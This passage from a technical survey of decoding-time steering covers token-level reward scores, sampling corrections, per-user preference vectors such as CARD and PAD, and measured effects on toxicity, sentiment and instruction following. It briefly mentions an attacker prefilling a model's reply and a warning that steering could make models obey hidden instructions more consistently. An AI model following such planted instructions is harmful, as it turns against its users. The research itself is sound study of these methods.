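They argue that each of these optima has merit and that no length is special. This is hard to accept as it stands, since people read and judge finished responses, which makes the full-length optimum the natural target. Their better argument is that PARGS takes less computation, because it needs only a reward for each candidate token at each step, while the exact next-token probabilities require sums over all possible endings.

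Controlled Decoding exactly solves the trade-off between average score and KL divergence for a single token, where the score is the expected final reward. Mudgal and colleagues note that this objective is more restrictive than the one used in preference fine-tuning, which covers whole responses.

Some training methods also score tokens by expected reward. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) defines a token's value as the average final reward when the model that generated the training responses also generates the rest of the response after that token.

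### Why the exact score is out of reach for long responses

Like Z(x), W sums over too many possible responses to compute exactly. Estimating it from a sample of continuations is unreliable, because the exponential means that rare endings with high rewards can dominate the average. Suppose one ending in a thousand has a reward of 10 and all the others have 0. At β = 1, W is about 23, and the rare ending contributes 22 of that. A sample of a hundred continuations would miss that ending about 90% of the time and give an estimate of 1. A sampler would also have to repeat the estimate for every candidate token at every step.

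Rejection sampling doesn't use token scores. It draws complete responses from the base model and accepts each with a probability proportional to exp(β · reward), which yields exact samples from q⋆. The expected number of attempts grows with how much likelier q⋆ can make a response than the base model does. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that even if q⋆ never makes any token more than twice as likely as the base model does, it can make a whole response of H tokens 2ᴴ times as likely. For 128 tokens, that is about 3 × 10³⁸. If W were available, the computation needed for token-by-token sampling would grow only in proportion to H.

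Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*, prove a related result about learning. In their setting, a system picks tokens one at a time, can't take them back, and sees a noisy reward only for the finished response. Without assumptions about the reward, every learning method has regret (the reward lost by not giving the best response) that grows exponentially with the maximum length. They avoid this by assuming that adding the same token to two texts of equal length never widens the difference in their value. Under this assumption, choosing greedily is nearly optimal. But the assumption can easily fail, since "The mushroom is very" and "The mushroom is not" may seem equally good until the word "safe" follows both. The result is also about finding the best response, not sampling from q⋆.

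A developer can still train a network to approximate W by using CD-FUDGE's procedure with exp(β · reward) as the target. The network's estimates have errors, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that small errors can add up over a long response.

In one of their examples, the base model writes the letters a, b and c at random, and the target allows only responses without c. Exact steering then chooses a and b equally often. Now suppose the learned W is 10% too high for any text that ends in a. The sampler would pick a 52.4% of the time. This is hardly noticeable in 100 letters, but over 10,000 letters the sampler would produce about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000. That is nearly five standard deviations too many, so the steered and target distributions barely overlap.

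In their second example, the scorer lags one token behind. It gives all candidates at a step the same score, so steering has no effect, even though the score contains information about whether the previous token was a good choice.

Errors don't build up this way if the learned scores are consistent with one another. Scores are consistent when the W of each partial response equals the average W one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Such scores are exact for some reward, though perhaps not the intended one. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the exact scores as the solution to a Bellman equation, which links the value at each step to the values at the next. The log-ratio of two language models is consistent at a strength of 1 because the reweighted probabilities sum to 1.

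### How large the gap is, and whether it matters

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) provide the most direct measurement in *PoEM*. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-0.6B by reinforcement learning, each on a different simple reward such as formality or vocabulary diversity. To predict the result of training on a mixture of rewards, they compute the log-ratio of each copy's token probabilities to the original model's, then add a weighted sum of these log-ratios to the original model's logits at each token. If every copy were the ideal result for its reward, applying the same weights to whole responses would give the ideal result for the mixture. Token-by-token sampling differs from this because it rescales the probabilities at each token.

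The probabilities that the token-by-token and whole-response versions give a response differ, apart from a constant, by the product of the sums at each token before rescaling. Hamidieh and colleagues could therefore sample token by token and reweight the results to estimate what the whole-response version would produce. They did this for three mixtures at two strengths, with 64 responses to each of 16 prompts. The last two columns give the distance from a model trained on the mixture, where 0 means identical and 1 means as far as the original model.

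| Models combined | Strength | KL between versions, per 96-token response | Change in reward from reweighting | Distance, token by token | Distance, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | +0.02 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.48 | +0.02 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.59 | −0.03 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.72 | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

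The two distributions clearly differ, and the difference grows when the method combines more models or steers harder, but the reward, measured in standard deviations, hardly changes. Of the two, the token-by-token distribution is closer to the fine-tuned model in all six cases, significantly so in five. The fine-tuned model only approximates the ideal distribution q⋆, so a method can be further from q⋆ and still better predict what fine-tuning produces.

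This is encouraging for token-by-token steering, but the test was fairly easy. The model was small, the responses were short, and the rewards were formulas that measure features of the text. The scores were log-ratios from models that all started from the one being steered, which limits the damage from rescaling. GenARM's scores may fit the base model less well, and nobody appears to have published the same measurement for them. The estimate for the largest gap is also the least reliable, because reweighting the 64 responses per prompt left an effective sample size of only about seven.

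Mudgal and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning on average reward and whole-response KL divergence, the two quantities in the fine-tuning objective. They note that this favours the fine-tuned models, which optimise that objective directly. But when the reward was response length, both versions of Controlled Decoding, applied token by token, gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than DPO. Length was the favourable case for token-by-token steering, so this result shows only that a method with a different target can do well on the fine-tuning objective.

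An unreliable reward model is also a reason to avoid q⋆. The exact score gives extra weight to a small chance of a very high reward, and that reward may be a mistake. Suppose the reward of 2 in the two-step example should have been 0. The true average reward is then the probability of beginning with Y, which is 0.62 under q⋆, 0.69 with expected-reward scoring, and 0.24 with the autoregressive reward model. Expected-reward scoring does better than q⋆ here, despite being less faithful, because it gives less weight to the overrated ending.

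### Correcting the distribution with more samples

Importance sampling can correct the token-by-token distribution after the responses are generated. If GenARM's rule generates 1,000 responses in the two-step example, about 755 begin with X and 245 with Y. Weighting each response by its sum before rescaling, 0.195 for X and 1 for Y, gives effective counts of 147.5 and 245. The share of X is then 0.376, as in q⋆. Drawing one response according to these weights gives a nearly exact sample from q⋆, but requires generating all 1,000.

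Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights while the text is being written. It keeps several partial responses, extends each by a token, weights them by how promising they look, and then resamples, copying promising ones and dropping poor ones. Rashid and colleagues describe a 2024 version by Zhao and colleagues that learns a function for each length to estimate the weights. The result approaches q⋆ as the number of partial responses grows, but with only a few, the correction may come too late. In the example, the problem with X shows up only at the second token. With four partial responses, the chance that all of them have begun with X by then is one in three, and resampling would have no Y to copy.

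Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, instead lets the sampler either add a token or erase the last one at each step, with probabilities that depend on the base model and the learned scores. The sampler is likely to erase a token that results in a low score. If the rewards for finished responses are correct, the distribution of finished responses converges to exactly q⋆, even when the scores for unfinished text are imperfect. When generating balanced brackets and Python test cases, VGB matched the target distribution better than simpler samplers did, though erasing and rewriting take extra steps.

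Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, revise complete responses, so they need no score for unfinished text. Their method, energy-based decoding, starts from the best of four responses. It then picks a point in the text, has the base model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version with probability

min(1, exp(β · (new score − old score)))

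A higher-scoring version always replaces the old one, and at the experiments' β = 3.5, a version that scores 0.5 lower replaces it 17% of the time. The base model's probabilities cancel out of this rule because the base model writes the replacement. If repeated indefinitely, the procedure would sample from q⋆, but the experiments stop after 12 rewrites. The scores are rewards standardised with the mean and spread of the first four responses, so the target also varies somewhat from run to run.

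Energy-based decoding raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 score of Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without instruction training, from 8.8 to 44.5. Average time per question on open-ended tasks rose from 21 to 415 seconds. The main comparison omits best-of-N, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from sampling closer to q⋆ and how much from trying many responses and favouring high rewards. The tuning runs give one hint, since a larger starting pool of 25 responses reached an accuracy of 0.814, compared with 0.792 for the best number of rewrites.

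*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a reward-tilted distribution, but uses it to search for a high-reward response. The method adds random noise to the vectors from which the model computes its logits, generates a batch of responses, and shifts the average noise toward the values that produced high rewards. After several rounds, it returns the highest-reward response found. Reward rises faster with the number of samples than it does with best-of-N, but the output isn't a sample from q⋆. The tilt applies to the distribution of the noise, and the model always picks its most likely token after the noise is added.

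Any method that generates many responses should be judged against best-of-N, which needs no token scores. Mudgal and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found best-of-N to be almost the same as sampling from the reward-tilted distribution. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), which calls log W the soft value, matched best-of-N with 20–40% fewer queries on a fixed prompt. The method still takes far more computation than generating a single steered response.

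## Preference vectors as the source of the score

Most of the scores described so far come from large neural networks that learned one set of preferences, pooled from many people. But users differ, and a service with a million users can't train and store a reward model for each of them. Preference vectors avoid this by splitting the score into two parts. A shared network computes how strongly each candidate token expresses certain features of the text, and each user's preference vector, a short list of numbers, sets the weight of each feature. To serve another user, the system only has to swap the vector.

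### From a hidden state to token scores

CARD, the method that Song and colleagues built to imitate individual writing styles, is the plainest example. Before each token, the base model computes hidden states, lists of a few thousand numbers that summarise the text so far. CARD combines those of several layers into one list, h, and turns it into steering scores in four steps:

1. A matrix P projects h to a much shorter list, z, of J numbers. The main experiments use J = 128.
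2. CARD multiplies each entry of z by the matching entry of the user's preference vector, λ.
3. A matrix U, which has a row of J numbers for every token in the vocabulary, maps the products to token scores.
4. CARD multiplies the scores of the top-k tokens by β and adds them to those tokens' logits, using the unmasked rule.

As formulas, the first three steps are

z = P h

s(v) = U(v, 1) · λ₁ · z₁ + … + U(v, J) · λ_J · z_J

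Here is a case with J = 2 and two tokens, A with the row (1, 0.2) and B with the row (2, −0.5):

| z | Preference vector | Products | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (0.5, −1) | (0.5, −2) | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| (1, 2) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 2) | 0.9 | 0 |
| (1, −2) | (0.5, −1) | (0.5, 2) | 0.9 | 0 |

For the first user, steering at β = 1 multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(1.9), or about 6.7. Changing the second entry of the vector from −1 to 1 reverses the preference, and steering then multiplies the odds by 0.41. The last row shows the first user at a point in the text where z₂ has the opposite sign, and there the same vector favours A. The words that a preference vector favours therefore depend on the text so far.

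A large entry in a preference vector need not reflect a stronger preference than a small one, because doubling λ₂ and halving the second number in every row of U would leave all the scores unchanged. Song and colleagues acknowledge that people can't directly interpret the learned dimensions.

### Learning the vector from what the user wrote

Song and colleagues compute an embedding of each user's past texts, cluster the embeddings, and train one LoRA adapter per cluster on its members' writing. After this training, both the original Qwen3-8B weights and the adapters stay fixed.

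Each preference pair comes from a prompt in the user's history, such as an article that needs a headline. The preferred response is the one the user wrote, and the group model writes the other, so no human has to compare responses. Both responses cover the same topic, so they differ mostly in style. A random text by someone else would also differ in subject, and the vector might encode that instead.

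P, U and the users' vectors then learn from a Bradley-Terry loss on the steered probabilities q:

loss = −log σ(log q(user's text) − log q(group model's text))

Unlike DPO, CARD does not subtract each text's log-probability under the starting model, and this changes what training does. Suppose the group model gives the user's headline a log-probability of −30 and its own headline −10. CARD's loss starts at 20 if the scores start near zero, while DPO's starts at 0.69 for every pair. Training with CARD therefore keeps adjusting the scores until the user's text becomes the likelier of the two, which takes the largest corrections for people who write least like their group.

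For a new user, the system finds the nearest cluster and trains only λ on that person's history. This adds 128 numbers to the roughly 20 million in P and U that users share.

CARD steers the logits of Qwen3-8B with a group adapter. All the weights are frozen at decoding time, but the adapter means that some fine-tuning has already been done. Only the personalisation to individuals comes from decoding-time steering.

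CARD's training also fixes the scale of the scores, which training a separate reward model does not. In the loss, q is the distribution steered at β = 1, so training fits the size of λ to that strength. Setting β to 2 then doubles a correction that was already meant to be the right size.

### How much of the gain comes from the vector

Song and colleagues tested CARD on two benchmarks of personalised writing, LaMP for short texts and LongLaMP for longer ones. The table gives ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words the output shares with what the user wrote. The retrieval column shows the better score of two systems that put up to four of the user's past texts in the prompt.

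| Task | Unpersonalised | Retrieval | CARD | CARD's gain over unpersonalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines (LaMP-4) | 0.146 | 0.178 | 0.218 | 49% |
| Titles of scholarly papers (LaMP-5) | 0.425 | 0.456 | 0.459 | 8% |
| Tweet paraphrases (LaMP-7) | 0.497 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 5% |
| Paper abstracts (LongLaMP) | 0.331 | 0.382 | 0.411 | 24% |
| Reddit posts (LongLaMP) | 0.247 | 0.250 | 0.252 | 2% |
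| Product reviews (LongLaMP) | 0.292 | 0.398 | 0.405 | 39% |

CARD beats retrieval on every task, but by only 0.003 on scholarly titles and 0.002 on Reddit posts. The gain on headlines, from 0.146 to 0.218, is large in percentage terms. But headlines average about ten words, so it amounts to less than one additional matching word per headline.

The next table removes parts of the method and varies the length of the vector:

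| Version | LaMP-4 | LaMP-5 | LaMP-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalised | 0.146 | 0.425 | 0.497 |
| Group LoRA without the vector | 0.148 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Vector without group LoRA | 0.207 | 0.449 | 0.507 |
| Both, J = 32 | 0.149 | 0.402 | 0.447 |
| Both, J = 64 | 0.195 | 0.446 | 0.511 |
| Both, J = 128 | 0.218 | 0.459 | 0.521 |
| Both, J = 256 | 0.183 | 0.451 | 0.473 |

By this measure, the group adapter alone yields almost no gain, and most of the improvement comes from the vector. Using both yields more than the sum of their separate gains on all three tasks, perhaps because the adapter brings a group's typical phrases into the top-k set.

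Capacity alone doesn't explain how the vector's length, J, affects the results. With J = 32, CARD does worse than no personalisation on LaMP-5 and LaMP-7, although a vector of 32 zeros would have reproduced the group model. CARD also does worse with J = 256 than with J = 128, although the longer vector can represent everything the shorter one can. Both drops must come from training, for example from fitting quirks of a small history. The choice of layers also matters. On LaMP-4, taking h from one layer gave 0.125, below the unpersonalised score, while four layers gave 0.218 and eight gave 0.193.

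Quality rose as Song and colleagues raised the strength from low to moderate values, but dropped sharply on all tasks when they raised it further, as the user's signal overwhelmed the content. ARGS showed the same over-steering with a reward model instead of a preference vector.

ROUGE is a narrow test of personal style because it credits tone only when the output uses the same words as the reference. LaMP-4 includes the headline "How I Got 'Rich'". "How I Got Fired" would match three of its four words and score 0.75, while "My Road to Wealth" would score 0.

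On LaMP-4, the group adapter accounts for most of the gain in personalisation ratings but almost none of the gain in ROUGE. GPT-5.2 rated outputs from 1 to 5 for how well they suited the user, given a profile and the user's own text. The adapter alone raised the average rating by 66.7% over the unpersonalised model, and full CARD raised it by 76.4%. On LaMP-5 and LaMP-7, the adapter accounts for about half of the gain in ratings. Human raters gave the adapter even more credit, with gains of 70% to 94% across the three tasks. They also rated CARD's scholarly titles 10.5% higher than the titles the users had written, so text that seems personal to an outside rater can differ from what the person would write.

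None of these tests isolates the effect of the 128 personal numbers, because removing the vector removes the whole correction, including whatever P and U learned about users in general. Every training pair sets a person's text against a model's, so the shared matrices could learn to make any output sound less like a model, which would help with every user. The results for short histories fit this suspicion. With only five past texts per user, CARD reached about 0.216 on LaMP-4, which is a high score to get from 128 numbers fitted to so little text. Giving every user the same vector, or swapping vectors between users, would show how much of the improvement is personal. Song and colleagues report neither test.

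### Deriving the vector from a description

A preference vector can also come from a written description. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B that reads a preference, such as a wish for humour, and outputs a vector w of 4,096 weights. It also computes features φ for each candidate token from the log-ratio between the trained model and its starting version. The steering score is the weighted sum of the features:

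s(v) = w · φ(text so far, v)

Training first holds w fixed while the model learns the features, then freezes the features and trains only the layer that outputs w. At decoding time, PAD adds the scores to the log-probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens at β = 1 and picks the token with the highest sum. PAD needs only a new description for a new preference, whereas CARD has to fit a vector to examples. PAD's reward model also works with other base models without retraining. CARD applies P to the hidden states of one particular model, so a different base model needs new matrices.

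Chen and colleagues justify the split between w and φ with successor features, an idea from reinforcement learning. If the reward of each token is a weighted sum of features, the expected reward of the rest of the response is the sum of its expected features, with the same weights. One could therefore learn the expected features once and apply any user's weights to them.

Like Controlled Decoding's score, this score ignores later steering. Later steering makes the ending depend on w too, so the exact score is not a weighted sum. Suppose an opening leads to a joke half the time and to a serious reply half the time. Jokes have a humour feature of 1 and serious replies have −1, and two users give humour weights of 1 and −1. The expected reward is zero for both users. But if steering continues at β = 1, each user can still get the ending they like, and the exact score, log W, is 0.43 for both.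 A weighted sum with only the humour feature can't give both users 0.43, because changing the sign of the weight changes the sign of the score. The model would need another feature for openings that keep both endings available.

Tests of PAD show a related cost of asking one vector to do several things. The table gives average rewards on prompts from HelpSteer2, first when PAD steered toward one quality at a time and then when it steered toward all three together:

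| Quality | Llama-3-8B-SFT, unsteered | One at a time | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Harmlessness | 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.80 |
| Humour | −0.56 | 1.57 | 0.94 |

Steering toward all three qualities lowered helpfulness below its unsteered level, and GPT-4 preferred the steered reply for helpfulness only 43% of the time. Humour rose far more than the other two qualities in both cases, so an average over the three mostly reflects the gain in humour. Some of the conflict may come from the preferences themselves, since a funnier answer can be less useful.

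Song and colleagues ran PAD as a baseline on LaMP, giving it a summary of each user's history as the description. PAD scored 0.158 on LaMP-4, compared with 0.207 for CARD without group LoRA. This suggests that fitting the vector to a user's texts captures wording that a summary loses, although the two methods also compute their features differently.

### PALC, a correction without a personal vector

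Lee and In (2026), in *PALC*, use a structure close to CARD's but leave out the user. A small module compresses the frozen model's hidden state and expands the result into a correction for every logit. One scaling factor sets the strength. According to Papernotes' *PALC*, a machine-written summary of the paper, the correction is

s(v) = row v of U · ReLU(P h)

where ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. In CARD, multiplication by λ takes the place of the ReLU.

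The summary gives results for the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B from the ARGS experiments, with GPT-5 as the judge. PALC with a bottleneck of 256 numbers beat the unsteered model by 54.7% to 38.3% and ARGS by 55.3% to 44.3%, but lost to GenARM by 43.7% to 55.0%. The module has 9.2 million weights and added 8% to generation time, so it came fairly close to GenARM's 7-billion-parameter reward model with very little computation. These results are also relevant to the missing test of CARD, because they show that a low-dimensional correction can improve replies when it is the same for every user.

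Lee and In conclude that human preferences concentrate in surprisingly few dimensions. According to the Papernotes summary, a bottleneck of 16 numbers scored 53.7% against the unsteered model, counting ties as half a win, compared with 58.2% for 256 numbers and only 18.3% for 4,096. The largest module could have represented the same corrections as the smaller ones, so its low score, like CARD's drop at J = 256, probably comes from training. The results show that a few dimensions are enough for PALC's modest gains, but GenARM's win means there may be preferences that PALC doesn't capture.

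### A vector added just before the output layer

Some methods add a vector to the model's last hidden state instead of to its logits. If nothing but the output layer comes afterwards, the two are equivalent. The output layer computes each logit as a dot product between the hidden state h and a fixed row of weights wᵥ for the token, sometimes with a constant bias. Adding a vector u gives

wᵥ · (h + u) = wᵥ · h + wᵥ · u

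The first term is the original logit and the second is a steering score. The frozen layers never process the changed hidden state, so the equivalence also holds at later decoding steps.

If the vector u is the same at every step, each token gets a fixed bonus or penalty regardless of the preceding text. Such a vector can encourage emoji or discourage "kindly", but it can't raise the score of "Sure" after a harmless request and lower it after a dangerous one.

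*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate vector for each position in the response. The method samples several responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and adjusts the vectors toward the better responses over several rounds. The resulting vectors are fitted to one prompt rather than to one user. The vector for the tenth token is the same whatever the first nine are, so it may fit badly if the wording shifts by a word. The method found responses with a higher average reward than competing methods did in six of seven combinations of model and task.

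Entesari and colleagues penalise large corrections based on how the output layer responds, not on vector length, because two vectors of equal length can have very different effects on the probabilities. For a small correction, the KL divergence of a step is about half the variance of the added scores under the base model. In the earlier four-token example, this estimate gives 0.10 nats at β = 0.5, where the true value is 0.12. At β = 4 it gives 6.3 instead of 2.7, so it is useful only for gentle steering.

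A small network can also compute u from the current hidden state, which makes the correction depend on the text. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) tests adapters of this kind, though its aim is to raise the probability of particular answers and not to match preferences. Its linear version squeezes the hidden state through 96 numbers. It has 786,432 weights, far fewer than CARD's U alone, because it uses the model's existing output rows. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) presents LM-Steer, which instead applies a learned matrix M to the output rows and adds the result to them, scaled by a strength. All of these corrections have a similar form:

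| Correction | Steering score of token v | Depends on the text so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector before the output layer | wᵥ · u | No |
| Linear adapter before the output layer | wᵥ · (B A h) | Yes |
| LM-Steer | h · (M wᵥ) | Yes |
| PALC | row v of U · ReLU(P h) | Yes |
| CARD | row v of U · (λ times P h, entry by entry) | Yes, and on the user |

### Vectors inside the model and vectors of weights

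A vector added to an inner layer has a less predictable effect, because it passes through nonlinear layers before the output. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) takes the difference between the model's activations on preferred and rejected responses and adds it to inner layers. This requires no gradient training, but finding the vector's effect on the logits requires running the model with and without it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison by measuring how far the vector shifts the gap between the logits of two opposite answers. The same vector can shift this gap by different amounts on different prompts.

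The term "preference vector" can also refer to a much larger vector, the difference between two models' weights. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tune one copy of a model on preference pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. They subtract the second copy's weights from the first's, which gives a vector with one entry for every weight, or about 8 billion entries for an 8-billion-parameter model. They then multiply this vector by a chosen strength and add it to the base model's weights. Users can adjust the strength without retraining, as they can adjust β, but each setting produces a model with different weights.

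*Distribution-Aligned Decoding*, by Hu and colleagues, uses a "steering vector" that acts on the logits of the model that writes the text. The method recomputes this vector at every step, with one score for each token in the vocabulary. A CARD vector, by contrast, is a short, stored description of a user from which the model computes such a list of scores.

### What a short vector cannot express

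A preference vector with fewer dimensions than there are tokens can't produce some patterns of scores. Take J = 2 again, and let the first number in a token's row represent enthusiasm and the second formality. Four possible replies have the rows "Yay" (1, 0), "Noted" (0, 1), "Delighted" (1, 1) and "OK" (0, 0). If the products of λ and z are a and b, the scores are a, b, a + b and 0. The scores of "Yay" and "Noted" always add up to the same total as those of "Delighted" and "OK", so no vector can put both "Yay" and "Noted" above both of the others. This means no vector can represent the preferences of someone who likes a reply to be enthusiastic or formal but not both.

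With realistic sizes, such as ten corrected tokens and a vector of 128 numbers, some vector will usually produce any ten scores we want at a single step. But CARD has to use the same vector at every step of every text, and after thirteen steps there are 130 scores to set, more than the vector has entries.

*On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) describes this limit through the rank of a table. The table has a row for every possible text so far, a column for every next token, and a score in each cell. Its rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. For one CARD user, the rank can't exceed J, because each of the J entries contributes one pattern. Methods such as RAD, which run the reward model separately on each candidate, don't have this limit.

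Their example of a high-rank preference is a list of people. Each first name has one correct surname, which scores 1, and the surnames earlier in the list score 0. The data don't specify the other scores, but the table for n people has rank n whatever those scores are, so a list of 129 people is enough to rule out an exact fit with J = 128.

Steering doesn't always need exact scores, though. If we place the first names and their surnames at matching points around a circle, two numbers per name are enough to give the correct surname the highest score every time. But with 129 people and points at distance 1 from the centre, its score is only 0.0012 higher than those of the surnames next to it. Turning that into a logit gap of 1 would take a strength of more than 800, which would raise several other surnames by nearly as much. So even when a low-rank score can distinguish many individual cases,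 separating them sharply can take a very large strength.

Many preferences don't need such distinctions. If each word has the same score in every context, the table has rank 1. This is roughly true of insults when the aim is to avoid toxicity. Troshin and colleagues found that the scores RAD learned for toxicity and sentiment had a rank well below the number of tokens and usually below the width of the reward model. They then trained a low-rank version to imitate RAD's scores. This version needs one pass of the reward model per step instead of one per candidate. It matched RAD's trade-off between toxicity and fluency and did slightly better on sentiment. A version trained directly on the labels did slightly worse.

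The base model's own logits also have a simpler structure than their number suggests. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that tables of logits across many prompts and responses have low approximate rank in a wide range of models. They could generate a response to one prompt from a weighted combination of the model's outputs on unrelated prompts. A low-rank correction over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens is therefore less crude than it may seem. This finding doesn't establish whether 128 dimensions can capture how one person writes, which is probably harder than capturing toxicity or sentiment.

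People also write differently in different situations. Suppose a user is formal in work emails and casual with friends, and a vector has only one entry for formality. Fitting it to both kinds of text could leave the entry near zero because the two styles offset each other, which gives the group's average style in both places. Two entries would solve this if one feature were active only in emails and the other only in messages to friends, but P would have to learn that division from the training users. Song and colleagues list diverse and changing preferences among the things a single vector may fail to represent. When someone's style changes over time, refitting 128 numbers is easy, but the system has to decide which old texts still reflect that person's preferences.

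## What steering changes in the text and what it leaves alone

A steering score, whether from a large reward model or a short preference vector, affects the text only by changing which tokens are chosen. In experiments, this has been enough to change tone easily and to make models follow instructions more closely, while accuracy has risen in some cases and fallen in others.

### Tone, fluency and variety

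Deng and Raffel tested RAD on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. The base model generated 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. Perspective, an online service, rated the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. In the table, the toxic rate is the chance that at least one of the 25 scores above 0.5. Variety is the number of distinct word pairs relative to the length of the text. All the steered rows use k = 20.

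| Base model and strength | Toxicity of worst continuation | Toxic rate | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.384 | 25.7% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 Large, β = 10 | 0.265 | 7.6% | 12.5 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 Large, β = 100 | 0.148 | 0.5% | 13.7 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 Large, β = 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 20.0 | 0.76 |
| LLaMA 65B, unsteered | 0.337 | 21.5% | 10.4 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 65B, β = 100 | 0.232 | 8.1% | 12.3 | 0.81 |
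| LLaMA 65B, β = 500 | 0.133 | 1.9% | 28.6 | 0.70 |

With GPT-2 Large, a steering strength of β = 100 cut the toxic rate from one prompt in four to one in 200 and made the text only slightly less fluent. The loss of variety at lower strengths probably comes from the top-k restriction, because variety stayed at 0.81 from β = 10 to β = 100 and was 0.84 over the same range with k = 50. Fluency and variety both fell clearly only when β was raised above 100.

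The same small reward model had less effect on LLaMA. LLaMA's size made little difference, since the worst continuation averaged 0.221 for the 7-billion-parameter model at β = 100 and 0.232 for the largest. Deng and Raffel suspect the effect was weaker because the reward model, built on GPT-2 Small, splits text into tokens differently from LLaMA, which can distort its scores. They recommend a reward model from the same family as the base model.

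Sentiment depended heavily on the prompt. After neutral prompts, GPT-2 Large wrote positive continuations 50% of the time, and steering at β = 10 with k = 20 raised this to 86%. After negative prompts, the same settings raised the share only from 0% to 20%. At β = 60, the share was still only 53%, and perplexity was more than twice its unsteered level.

Steering toward a tone can also change a text's subject and factual claims. Given the prompt "Meanwhile the iron and lead", the unsteered model wrote about a transfer that might succeed and a dangerous heart problem. When RAD steered the model toward positive sentiment, using a reward model that scored only sentiment, the continuation described industries that support the British working class.

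Steering doesn't always make replies more alike. Rashid and colleagues generated ten replies to each of 50 UltraFeedback prompts and measured the overlap among replies to the same prompt. The overlap was 0.203 with PARGS and 0.230 with unsteered top-k sampling, a difference of about two standard errors. A score can make replies more varied if it raises the probability of openings that the base model rarely uses.

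### Following instructions

The main test in *SyRuP* uses Multifaceted-Bench, which has 921 requests with system prompts that ask for a particular style, level of knowledge, amount of detail and degree of caution. GPT-4o mini rates each reply from 1 to 5 against a rubric for that system prompt. In a second test, IFEval, a program rather than a model checks whether replies to 541 prompts meet requirements such as "do not use any commas".

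| Base model | Rating, unsteered | Rating, SyRuP | IFEval, unsteered | IFEval, SyRuP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.25 | 3.95 | 31.5% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.81 | 4.23 | 62.3% | 65.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.91 | 4.32 | 65.3% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.36 | 4.52 | – | – |

The rating gains are smaller for models that already follow the system prompt well. On IFEval, SyRuP scored within the margin of error of three other steering methods, including GenARM, so the IFEval results are better evidence for steering in general than for SyRuP in particular.

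Much of SyRuP's improvement did not need a learned score, because the base model already responded to the system prompt, but too weakly. SyRuP combines a learned reward with a second term that amplifies the system prompt's effect on the logits. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reward alone raised the rating from 3.25 to 3.43, the second term alone raised it to 3.68, and the two together raised it to 3.95.

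Multifaceted-Bench pairs each request with several system prompts, so the researchers also graded each reply against the rubrics for the other prompts. Under mismatched rubrics, SyRuP's rating fell from 3.95 to 3.58 and the unsteered model's from 3.25 to 3.12. SyRuP's larger drop shows that its replies fit their own system prompts more closely than the unsteered model's do. But SyRuP still led by 0.46 under the mismatched rubrics, so about two-thirds of its original 0.70 lead seems to come from qualities that most of the rubrics reward.

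Steering had mixed results in conversations with several turns. In one test, the user's instructions contradicted the system prompt over several turns. Qwen2.5-1.5B met all the system prompt's requirements 6.5% of the time without steering and 25.0% with SyRuP. On SysBench, a set of Chinese conversations, SyRuP raised the success rate for individual replies from 12.4% to 14.8% but lowered it for whole sessions from 6.8% to 4.4%.

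Following the system prompt more closely is an improvement only if the prompt is good. The paper warns that SyRuP could also make a model follow hidden or undesirable instructions more consistently.

### Accuracy on questions with right answers

Rashid and colleagues' English-to-German translation test is too small to show whether steering improves accuracy. Their preference pairs ranked corrected machine translations above the uncorrected versions. PARGS scored 1.5 BLEU points higher than the unsteered model, but the standard error of that difference is about 5 points if the errors in the two scores are independent. Detecting a true difference of 1.5 points would take roughly 40 times as many sentences, or fewer if the analysis compared the two models' translations of each sentence.

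Lin and Zhang provide better evidence because they ran ARGS as a baseline on several kinds of tasks. They paired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a weaker 3-billion-parameter one. In the first row of the table, an attacker has already written the start of the model's reply.

| Measure | 8B, unsteered | 8B, ARGS | 3B, unsteered | 3B, ARGS |
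|---|---|---|---|---|
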